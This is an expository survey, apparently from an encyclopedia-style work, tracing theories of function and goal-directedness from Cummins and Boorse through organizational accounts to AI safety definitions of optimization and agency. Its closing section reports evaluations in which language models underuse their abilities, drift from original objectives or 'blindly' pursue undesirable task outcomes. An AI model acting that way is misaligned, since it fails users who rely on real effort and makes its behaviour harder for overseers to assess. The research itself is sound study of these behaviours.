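Cummins proposed the causal-role theory in 1975, after rejecting the idea that functions explain why parts are there. He distinguished two ways of explaining what a thing can do. One is to apply a general law, as when Archimedes' principle explains that a cork rises in water because it weighs less than the water it displaces. The other is to divide the job into simpler tasks and work out who does each one and in what order. An engineer has to do this to explain how an assembly line makes a car, because no general law explains it. A worker's function on the line is the task that appears in the engineer's explanation, so whistling while he works is not part of his function.

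Physiologists explain how the body transports oxygen in the same way.

| Part | What it can do | Role in carrying oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Pass oxygen from air into blood | Load the blood |
| Heart | Pump | Push the blood around the body |
| Capillaries | Let oxygen through their thin walls | Deliver it to the tissues |

Biologists can explain the heart's ability to pump by the abilities of its valves and muscle cells, and continue this way until ordinary physics and chemistry explain each step.

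Cummins defines a part's function relative to an analysis of how a system *s* is able to do *b*. A part *x* has the function of doing *a* in *s* if *x* can do *a* in *s* and the analysis correctly explains how *s* does *b* partly by citing that ability. In the example, *a* is pumping and *b* is carrying oxygen. Heart sounds are not part of this analysis, so making them is not a function of the heart relative to it.

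Cummins also considered a rival analysis in which heart sounds do have a place. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises combine into one, and the heartbeat explains why the combined noise throbs. He thought an analysis is more worth giving when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the explanation depends heavily on how the parts are organized. The analysis of the noise does badly by all three standards, since it only adds noises together. Cummins accepted that these standards are matters of degree and don't provide a sharp line, which he said may be philosophically disappointing but can't be helped.

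The definition does not require a function to benefit the organism. Cummins imagined pigeons with plenty of food, no serious predators and no need to migrate, so flying only wasted energy. He thought their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly, because biologists would need the wings to explain how the birds flew.

### Clouds and stopped hearts

In 1989 Ruth Millikan objected that by this definition clouds have a function. Water evaporates from the sea, clouds form and release rain, and rivers carry the water back. In an analysis of how this cycle keeps soil moist enough for plants to grow, clouds have the function of making rain. Cummins can't easily dismiss this analysis as he did the one about noise, because the parts of the cycle do different things and the result depends on their order.

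Tugby collects similar examples from other philosophers. Mist helps produce rainbows, and rocks in a river help widen its delta, but meteorologists and geologists don't call these effects functions. Oncogenes, which can cause cancer, help explain how a tumor grows, but few people would say that their function is to damage the body.

Cummins could exclude such cases by requiring the system's ability to be a function too. Pumping would then be a function of the heart only if carrying oxygen were a function of the circulatory system. But whether carrying oxygen was a function would depend on whether it served a function of the whole animal, and an animal may not have a function. Cummins therefore lets the investigator choose which ability to explain.

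The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter objected that hearts would have had their functions even if nobody had ever taken an interest in them. Cummins has an answer similar to the one Sommerhoff gave about focal conditions. Once someone has chosen which ability to explain, the facts determine which parts contribute to it and how. The heart's role is therefore objective, but no more so than the cloud's.

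Another response is to accept that there are two kinds of function. Millikan treats "Cummins functions" as a second notion, useful in biology alongside her own. On this view, the objection is modest, because the cloud example shows only that the causal-role theory does not cover everything people mean by "function."

Broken parts raise a different problem. A heart that has stopped can't pump, so by Cummins's definition it does not have the function of pumping. It then seems wrong to say that the heart is malfunctioning, since a stone can't pump either and isn't malfunctioning. Cummins allowed that people may describe a safety device by what its designer intended, even if it doesn't work, but this doesn't apply to hearts because they have no designer.

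A defender can start by analyzing a healthy circulatory system, which has a pump in a certain place. The stopped heart is in that place but can't do the pumping that the analysis assigns to it, whereas the stone has no place in the system. This explains what a doctor means by malfunction, but only after someone has chosen the healthy system as the standard.

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2000 that the historical theory has no advantage here. If selection favored hearts that could pump, then a heart that can't pump does not belong to the type that selection favored. Historical theorists can answer that such a heart belongs to the type by descent, regardless of what it can do. A causal-role theorist can also use descent or anatomy to identify the organ as a heart, but identifying it this way doesn't imply that it ought to pump.

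### Contributing to a goal

Ernest Nagel and Christopher Boorse restricted functions to contributions toward a system's goal. In Boorse's definition, which Tugby quotes, a part performs a function at a given time if what it is doing then contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system. The moon causes tides, but causing them is not its function unless some system has tides as its goal.

Boorse distinguished performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting its owner on that occasion, but it does not have that function, because pocketbooks don't generally protect people from bullets. He defined an organ's normal function statistically, as a contribution to survival and reproduction within the range typical for members of the species of the same sex and similar age. An adult heart typically pumps about 5 liters of blood a minute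 at rest, so one that pumps only 2 falls below the typical range.

Boorse's account explains malfunction without requiring an investigator to choose a standard. But if an infection left most hearts able to pump only 2 liters a minute, that amount would become typical, and the damaged hearts would count as normal. Boorse could avoid this by calculating the typical range over a longer period that included healthier generations. The heart's normal function would then depend partly on the past, although not on natural selection.

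Effects that become common are another difficulty. Noses hold up eyeglasses, which help people see and so contribute to their goals. Karen Neander objected that if most people wore glasses, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Boorse accepted this and compared it to sea turtles using their flippers to dig. His reply is more convincing for the turtle than for the nose, because people who say that noses are not for holding up glasses usually mean that noses did not come about for that reason.

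The larger problem is that the theory depends on an account of goals, so every difficulty in defining goals is also a difficulty in defining functions. If a marble's goal is the bottom of a bowl, the bowl's slope has the function of returning the marble there. If the water cycle is goal-directed, as Tugby thinks it might well be, clouds again have the function of making rain.

Several goals can fit the same behavior, as with the thermostat that has a lamp beside it. The lamp has a function if the thermostat's goal is a warm metal strip, because it contributes to that goal, but it interferes if the goal is a warm room. In Boorse's own example, a bird's eating insects may contribute to the survival of the bird, its species or its genes, or to keeping the number of insects steady. Tugby replies that one activity can serve the goals of several systems, and that the functions are objective as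 long as the goals are. This reply works well for the bird, but it doesn't settle which goal the thermostat has.

Impossible goals are also a problem for Boorse's definition. Nothing can contribute to squaring the circle with ruler and compass, so by his definition neither tool performs a function toward that goal, even though someone attempting it uses both for that purpose.

### A candle and a cell

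Organizational theorists try to explain why an organism's survival matters to its functions without first defining goals in general. Peter McLaughlin, Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard developed early versions of this approach around 2000. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) gives a more exact version, in which a part has a function if it helps maintain an organization that in turn produces and maintains the part. The heart pumps blood to the lungs and liver, which help keep the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. Heart sounds don't help maintain the body, so making them is not a function of the heart.

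A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapor, which burns, while the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. If the flame cools too much, these processes stop. But the flame has no distinct parts that do different jobs and keep one another in existence. The flame does not make the wick that carries melted wax to it.

A cell makes the parts that control its chemistry. Bich, Mossio and colleagues call these parts constraints in *Biological regulation* (2015). A constraint changes how a process runs without being changed by that process while it runs. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, so it can act on the next molecule. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down, and the cell has to replace it.

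| Constraint | Process it controls | What the cell gains |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | The movement of molecules in and out | Enzymes and raw materials stay close enough together to react |
| Lipid-making enzymes | The reactions that make fatty molecules | New material for the membrane |
| Ribosomes | The joining of amino acids into proteins | New enzymes and new proteins for ribosomes |

Without the membrane, the enzymes and ribosomes would drift apart. Without the enzymes, the cell could not repair the membrane, and without the ribosomes, it could not replace the enzymes. These parts are constraints that depend on one another for their continued existence, and this mutual dependence is called closure of constraints. The cell is closed only in this sense, since it still needs food from outside.

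Closure differs from a feedback loop. A thermostat and a furnace affect each other through the temperature of the room, but neither builds or repairs the other. If someone disconnects them, both still exist, whereas the enzymes and ribosomes of a cell would eventually disappear if they stopped working together.

On this theory, unlike the historical one, the heart of the man's copy in the swamp has the function of pumping as soon as it helps maintain the body that maintains it. The theory can also explain why a surgeon would treat a leaky valve the same way in the man and his copy. Barandiaran and Rama report in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that Christensen and Bickhard held that the other organs "presuppose" the heart's pumping, because they can't maintain themselves without it. They need it to pump at a certain rate, which changes with circumstances. A leaky valve that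 prevents the heart from meeting that need is malfunctioning, whatever its history.

### Regulation without a fixed goal

Bich and colleagues used this framework to separate regulation from other ways in which a cell survives a perturbation. They thought biologists had grouped very different mechanisms together by looking only at whether the system recovers. Even a simple chemical mixture at equilibrium tends to counteract a change, but it contains nothing specialized for doing so.

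A cell can recover through what Bich and colleagues call dynamic stability. A change in one part of its chemistry spreads to others, and their combined effects bring the cell back to a steady state. For example, the final product of a chain of reactions may attach to the first enzyme in the chain and slow it down, so that the cell makes less of the product when it builds up. This is negative feedback, but Bich and colleagues don't count it as regulation, because the response depends directly on how much product the reactions have made, and no separate part detects the change and selects a response.

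Regulation requires a part that the cell produces but that can respond independently of how fast the cell produces it. Their example is the *lac* operon, a group of genes that the bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. A protein called the repressor keeps these genes off, but lactose prevents it from doing so. A second protein must also turn the genes on, which it does only when glucose, the bacterium's preferred sugar, is absent.

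| Glucose | Lactose | Lactose-digesting genes |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Off |
| Present | Present | Off |
| Absent | Present | On |
| Absent | Absent | Off |

A cell contains only about four copies of the repressor. Lactose changes how these copies behave rather than how many the cell makes, and the cell switches to a different way of feeding itself. Bich and colleagues count the operon as a regulator because the cell makes it, specific conditions activate it, and the change it brings about helps the cell survive in those conditions.

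Robustness is broader than regulation, because it includes every way a system keeps working despite perturbations. Regulation can help with homeostasis, but it often works by changing what the cell does rather than keeping it the same. Bich and colleagues also argue that a cell without separate regulators would have trouble becoming more complex, because a change would take longer to spread through a larger network and the response would be less reliable.

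The distinction Bich and colleagues draw resembles the one between the tank with a drain and the toilet tank with its separate float. The float still wouldn't count as biological regulation, because the tank doesn't make it. The separation between regulator and regulated process also resembles Sommerhoff and Nagel's independence condition. But Bich and colleagues apply it only within a system that already maintains itself, so they don't need it to exclude the marble.

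### Eggs, sand dunes and history

Reproductive organs are a problem for a theory that defines functions by self-maintenance. A Pacific salmon's eggs do nothing to keep it alive, and it dies soon after spawning. One response is to give two definitions of function, one for parts that maintain the organism and another for parts that help it reproduce.

Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, wanted a single definition of function. They argued that parents and offspring belong to a larger organization that maintains itself across generations. A salmon's ovaries help maintain this organization by producing eggs, and the organization in turn produces new salmon with ovaries of their own.

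Critics answered that this reintroduces history. The mother's ovaries do not benefit from the eggs. The eggs give rise to ovaries in her daughters, so an event in an earlier generation explains why those ovaries exist. If a seal eats a young salmon before she spawns, her ovaries never contribute to another generation. If they had a function, it seems to have come from what her ancestors' ovaries did.

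Mossio and Saborido replied that their theory concerns how organisms are organized, not what past selection favored. They are right that the theory does not require selection, since it could assign a function to ovaries even if every salmon had always had the same kind. But Buller's weaker historical theory does not require competition between traits either, so the two theories are close on reproductive organs. They differ more on hearts, because a heart helps maintain the body that contains it.

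The same difficulty can arise within one lifetime. As a human hand forms in the womb, cells between the fingers self-destruct, which separates the fingers. The proteins that kill such a cell destroy the organization that was maintaining them. An organizational theorist can reply that these proteins help maintain the whole body, and that the body makes similar proteins in other cells. This reply is plausible, but it again moves from the particular part that acts to other parts of the same type.

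Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that the organizational theory gives functions to too many things. Closure of constraints seems to exclude one apparent example, the water cycle, in which clouds produce rain that fills the rivers and seas from which new clouds form. A constraint must survive the process it controls, but rain uses up the cloud.

Sand dunes are harder to exclude. On some coasts, grass slows the wind so that sand settles and builds a dune. The dune then shelters the grass, which traps more sand. The grass and the dune are distinct, each lasts through many gusts of wind, and each helps maintain the other. So the dune seems to have the function of sheltering the grass. An organizational theorist could accept this, since ecologists do attribute functions to parts of ecosystems. She could instead require a richer network of constraints, but she would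 then have to say how rich it must be. Garson considers three attempts by organizational theorists to avoid the objection and argues that all fail.

A defender can also say that the theory is meant to explain how living things are organized, not to match every use of the word "function." Millikan defended her historical theory similarly. If both defenses succeed, biologists would have to choose between the two theories by what each helps them explain, not by examples such as the dune and the swamp copy.

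### From functions to the goals of behavior

Barandiaran and Rama extend the organizational theory from parts of the body to behavior, starting with habits. Each time a person takes the same route to work, the nerve connections that lead her to take it grow stronger, so the habit helps maintain itself. A single habit is too simple to give a person goals, and they compare it to a parasite. But a person's habits also support one another, and Barandiaran and Rama think that together they form a self-maintaining organization, somewhat as enzymes and membranes do in a cell.

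On their account, an agent's most general goal is to maintain this organization, and more specific goals are means to it. Someone at a party may want a certain drink partly because it makes her feel at home with her friends. To drink it, she needs both the drink and a glass, and if the refrigerator is empty, she can try a shop. Failing to reach a specific goal matters because a more general goal depends on it.

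Barandiaran and Rama deny that a goal is simply the state toward which behavior tends, and like DiFrisco and Gawne they give death as the counterexample. They describe a goal instead as a temporary influence that shapes behavior until the agent reaches the goal or gives it up. They require three things of goal-directed behavior:

1. It must begin in a way that depends on the goal.
2. The agent must be able to adjust it when something interferes, or switch to another method.
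3. The way it ends must matter. After success, the agent moves on to something else. After failure, it tries again in a way that takes account of the failure, or turns to another goal.

The second requirement largely overlaps with Nagel's plasticity and persistence. The third excludes a machine that repeats a movement forever whatever the result, and it allows for goals that can't be reached. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a bird migrating to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. The bird still has a goal, because the place still guides its flight.

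Their main example is an error that infants make at about 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant often reaches toward A.

Barandiaran and Rama argue that this behavior is goal-directed even though it fails. Infants change direction if an experimenter moves the box at A while they are on their way to it, and they look at other people more after searching in the wrong place. The error comes from poor coordination between the infant's actions. The infant may look toward B while moving toward A, because the memory of earlier reaches competes with the memory of where the toy went. As evidence, they cite experiments in which infants did better at B when they could search standing up instead of sitting.

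This explains the failure without referring to natural selection, but it assumes that the infant wants the toy. If the infant's goal were to repeat a reach that had worked before, reaching for A would be a success. Barandiaran and Rama recognize that the habit of reaching for A also influences the infant and conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. An infant who finds nothing at A and immediately tries B probably wants the toy. Experimenters told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants do this, but the two found few published records of what infants do right after the mistake.

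## Which of the old objections apply to modern definitions of optimization?

A well-known definition of optimization in AI safety research is based on the idea that Barandiaran and Rama reject, that a goal is simply the state toward which behavior tends. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, toward a smaller set, the *target configuration set*, and that keeps this tendency despite perturbations. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts.

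One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and at each step subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2) from it. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and the guesses keep rising until they settle at about 1.4142. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall until they settle at the same value. Another example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

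Flint's terms closely match those of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel.

| Flint's term | Older counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Target configuration set | Nagel's goal state, Sommerhoff's focal condition | It describes the system and its surroundings together |
| Basin of attraction | The starting points in plasticity, Braithwaite's variancy | It covers states of the system as well as of its surroundings |
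| Perturbation | The disturbances in persistence | No part of the system has to compensate |

Flint discusses other AI researchers and the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which an attractor is a set of states that a system moves toward. He does not cite Sommerhoff, Braithwaite, Nagel or the cyberneticians.

A review published with the essay argues that Flint's condition about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation only moves the system to another configuration, and if that configuration is still in the basin, the system will head for the target anyway. If so, plasticity and persistence are the same property. Nagel distinguished them because persistence, for him, required one part of the system to compensate for a change in another.

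Flint's main innovation is to treat a system and its surroundings as a single closed system. He does this partly because, in cases like a growing tree, he sees no division between a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. He also proposes three measures. *Robustness* is how many kinds of perturbation a system can withstand, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly an observer can separate what optimizes from what it acts on. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. His definition has no independence condition.

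### The ball in the valley

Without an independence condition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizing system. Flint accepts this and calls it a weak case. Adding a robot that makes sure the ball gets to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Nagel's measure of directive organization did not guarantee that a marble would rank below a thermostat. Flint's measure does better because it takes into account the kinds of disturbance as well as their size.

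But Flint points out that the robot also adds ways to fail. Changing a single bit in its memory might make it push the ball uphill, whereas hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling down on its own. So which system is more robust depends on which perturbations the analyst counts.

Retargetability separates the robot from the bowl more clearly. Someone could change a few memory cells and have the robot take the ball anywhere in the valley. Tilting a round bowl with a radius of 20 centimeters by 1 degree moves its lowest point only about 3.5 millimeters along the surface. A retargetable system usually has a part that someone can alter while the rest goes on working, much like the link between an engine and its governor. Retargetability therefore restores some of what the independence condition was meant to capture, but Flint uses it to compare optimizing systems, not to exclude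 any. It also gives odd results for living things. A thermostat with a dial is more retargetable than an oak, because changing the shape of the oak's leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells.

Requiring a small target set also gives Flint's definition an advantage over earlier ones. The universe is becoming more disordered, but Flint counts it as at most an extremely weak optimizing system, and perhaps not one at all, because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered. The same reasoning answers the objection that animals tend toward death from many starting points. Far more arrangements of an animal's atoms are dead than alive, so death is not a small target. Flint does not say how much smaller than the basin a target must be.

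Other researchers are more reluctant to count the ball as an optimizer. *Defining optimization* lists attractors among the difficult cases because most people are interested in optimization for being unusual or impressive. The review of Flint's essay objects that his definition also covers pandemics and runaway global warming. It proposes that an agent must be able to learn, so that the agent can bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Perry and Tolman similarly took docility to be the mark of purpose. Requiring the ability to learn would exclude the ball, but also a thermostat.

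### Missing goals, extra goals and failure

Like Braithwaite, Flint avoids the logical problem of missing goals by treating a goal as a state rather than an object. But including the surroundings in the system creates another problem. If there are matches in the drawer, the system of the room and the man groping for matches in the dark will end in a configuration where he is holding one. If there are none, it won't, so the system is outside the basin even though he behaves the same way. An analyst can still describe him by what would happen in nearby configurations, but this does not work for someone trying to square the circle, because the target set is empty.

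The problem of multiple goals applies almost unchanged. A larger set that contains the target also attracts the system, and Flint's definition excludes it only if it is as large as the basin. For example, the builders in the chamber end up with a house that matches the blueprint. The set of all houses and the set of houses that match the blueprint each contain a tiny share of the possible arrangements of the materials, so both qualify as targets.

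The definition allows for occasional failure, since a large enough perturbation can push a system out of its basin, but regular failure is still a problem. Ehring's bird of prey, which always wounds and never kills, tends toward configurations with wounded prey, so under the definition its target is wounding rather than killing.

Whether the square-root program converges depends on the range of perturbations considered. Its basin is smaller than Flint's description, which includes every number the computer can store. From a guess of −1, the program settles at −1.4142. From 0 it does not move. From 30 it jumps to about −78 and then to 1,802, overshooting by more each time, as a machine does when its gain is too high. The program therefore converges on the positive square root of 2 from every guess between 1 and 10, but not from every guess between −10 and 10. Flint accepts that every basin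 is limited. He can also give Sommerhoff's reply that once the analyst has chosen a range, the facts determine whether the system converges.

### The bottle cap and the liver

The AI researcher Daniel Filan posed two cases that bring back the question of function. In one, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. There are far fewer ways for all the molecules to be inside than for each to be either inside or outside, so some definitions count the cap as an optimizer, which seems absurd. Flint answers that the water starts inside and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone puts a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in. This reply also excludes the doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues counted as a good regulator.

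In his other case, Filan asks whether a person's liver is optimizing their bank balance, since someone without a working liver would earn very little. He meant this as a challenge to a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, which measures optimization by how unlikely it is that an outcome ranking so high in an agent's preferences would arise by itself. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

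This is a reasonable answer about goals, but it leaves out what physiologists know, that the liver is for jobs such as clearing toxins and not for earning money. The selected-effects theory can explain the difference, since livers spread by keeping animals alive long before money existed. Boorse would have to allow that a liver can perform the function of helping its owner get rich, if that is the owner's goal, though this is not its normal function. Flint's definition identifies the system but does not assign jobs to its parts, so it cannot replace a theory of function. The bottle cap also has a function but no goal.

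### Agents and devices

A bank balance has no upper limit, so a person trying to earn more money has no final state to reach. Many AI researchers describe such goals with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. They have also proposed definitions of optimization that require more than convergence.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what a system senses and does, then compares two kinds of description. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "turn left at a wall." An agent takes whatever action best serves some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, then

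P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the recorded behavior, and *D* is the average for the device descriptions.

Newton's laws predict the curve of a falling stone, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the curve's shape. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is much easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its long list of numerical settings. Comparing goal-based and mechanical descriptions in this way can exclude the marble in the bowl without an independence condition, since mechanics predicts the marble's path better than a goal does.

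However, the answer depends on which descriptions the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues built a grid with walls and four colored balloons, in which a triangle moves one square at a time. They allowed four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices choose each move based on the previous move and what is in the next square.

Suppose a triangle that is already moving right makes ten more moves to the right across open floor, straight toward the red balloon. By Orseau and colleagues' formulas, *A* is at least 1/44 and *D* is 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is at least 86 percent. But a ball rolling across the floor would take the same path. The ball scores badly as a device because the observer does not know in advance that balls keep rolling and must spread probability over many other rules. A physicist would start with better device descriptions and could reach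 the opposite conclusion. Orseau and colleagues accept this, as the word "relative" in their subtitle suggests.

### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a mouse turns left in a maze because that leads to cheese, and an experimenter moves the cheese to the right. The mouse meets the definition if it learns to turn right, but not if it keeps turning left.

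This is close to an experimental version of Wright's requirement that behavior occur because it tends to bring about the goal. It excludes by-products, since a mouse whose running wears down its claws would run the same way on a floor too soft to wear them down. It also excludes the marble, since if its arrival at the bottom of the bowl rings a bell, disconnecting the bell does not change how the marble rolls.

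A fixed thermostat also fails, because unlike Ashby's homeostat it cannot adapt if someone rewires it. But its owner would notice the problem and have it repaired, so the thermostat and owner together would pass. Whether a system passes therefore depends on where the analyst draws its boundary and how long the system has to adapt.

To apply the method, an analyst has to label some variables as mechanisms, which determine how other variables behave. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues give no rule for choosing the mechanisms. The method finds an agent in a model of a mouse and its cheese if the model includes mechanism variables, but not if it omits them, although the causal structure is essentially the same in both cases.

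### Predicting a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, the cheese is on the left or the right, and a mouse goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Someone guessing at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese and succeeds 80 percent of the time gets an average of

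0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The method is called maximum entropy goal-directedness because the observer assumes the mouse's choices are as random as its level of success allows.

The observer can assume any level of success, so the measure gives some credit to an agent that often fails. It also gives a score of 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because an observer can use the cheese's location to predict its moves as well as those of a mouse that always runs toward it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest marking such cases with a minus sign.

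The measure partly answers the problem of multiple goals, because goals that are easy to meet by chance get low scores. Suppose a mouse can open one of four boxes, of which one contains cheddar, one contains brie and two contain no cheese, and it always opens the cheddar box. The goal "cheddar" scores 1.39 and "any cheese" only 0.69. If the mouse instead opens each cheese box half the time, "any cheese" still scores 0.69 but "cheddar" drops to 0.14.

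This preference for narrow goals can mislead. A mouse that likes all cheese but always takes the nearest piece would seem to want only that piece. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent still went to the nearest goal squares. It therefore appeared strongly directed at only those squares, although the others would have earned the same reward.

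Missing goals are a more serious problem. A system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. It calls the measure too permissive, because nothing the mouse does can distinguish searching for cheese from wandering at random. But every mouse in that grid scores zero, whether it searches every corner or falls asleep, so the measure is better described as too strict.

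The marble's score depends on what the analyst counts as an option. If the analyst counts every direction, the marble gets the maximum score because it always rolls toward the bottom. If the analyst counts only the motion that the laws of mechanics require, the marble has one option and scores zero. But a mouse's brain also obeys physical laws, so the analyst needs a reason to count alternatives for the mouse but not for the marble. The independence condition was supposed to supply that reason.

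The table compares how the four definitions handle the old objections.

| Objection | Flint | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The marble has a goal | Accepted | Avoided if the observer knows some mechanics | Avoided | Depends on the marble's options |
| The goal is missing | Avoided, except for impossible goals | Avoided if the observer allows for false beliefs | Avoided if the behavior would adapt when the goal was present | Applies |
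| Several goals fit | Applies | Depends on the goals the observer lists | Avoided for effects that an experimenter can separate | Partly avoided, but favors narrow goals |
| The system regularly fails | Applies | Allows for some errors | Avoided if the system still adapts | Allows for errors, but consistent failure can score as high as success |
| The analyst chooses the range | Accepted | Applies to the choice of descriptions | Applies to the choice of changes | Applies to the choice of variables and situations |

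Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One of their main arguments is a version of the problem of multiple goals. An observer can always make a goal more specific, from cheese to this piece of cheese, or this piece right now. They think a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but a score that depends on a model need not be a matter of opinion. Anyone who uses the same options and goal will get 0.19 for the first mouse.

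### Tests on language models

The problem of failure matters in practice when researchers test language models, because a model may do badly at a task either because it cannot do better or because it does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

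In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, choosing from three to five blocks whose heights it could measure only roughly. The experimenters also tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, and used that accuracy to simulate the towers it would have built by making full use of its abilities. If choosing blocks at random gives towers of 15 centimeters on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18, and the model's towers average 17, then its score is 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimeters it could have gained over random choice.

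A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow, so the formula handles failure better than a simple count of successes. The score is undefined for impossible goals, because no ability can improve on random behavior and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and then built a poor arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. In another test, the tower fell down partway through, and the experimenters tested persistence directly by recording whether the model rebuilt it. Apart from the Gemini models, the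 ranking matched the main results.

A low score does not show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far it pursued the goal in its instructions, and they point out that developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short. A model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that second goal quite effectively.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study whether a model gradually departs from its original objective over a long task. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tests computer-using agents for "blind" pursuit of a task, and scores whether an agent intended something undesirable separately from whether it succeeded. Another language model judges the intention from the agent's reasoning and actions, so the test still depends on interpretation.

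In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it found its way through mazes drawn in text. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance, which is evidence of plasticity. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could not tell from the moves alone whether the model had a second goal or a mistaken belief that the key would help it reach the first.

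Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the maze by training a small network to reconstruct it from the model's internal activity. They called the result a cognitive map, using Tolman's term. The map was blurry, but it usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, about 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been correct if the map had been accurate. They take this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

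This is the kind of internal evidence that Okasha thought a theory of goals would need, but it is not yet strong. Across maze sizes, about 87 percent of the model's moves were correct for the real maze and about 83 percent were correct for the decoded map, so the real maze predicted its behavior slightly better than the map. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize them. Arghal and colleagues tried a preliminary intervention on the model's internal representation of the maze. When they changed the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had decoded the map, the model's moves stayed the same. When they changed all layers at once, the moves changed, but only if the intervention was at the text of the maze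 or just before the model gave its move.
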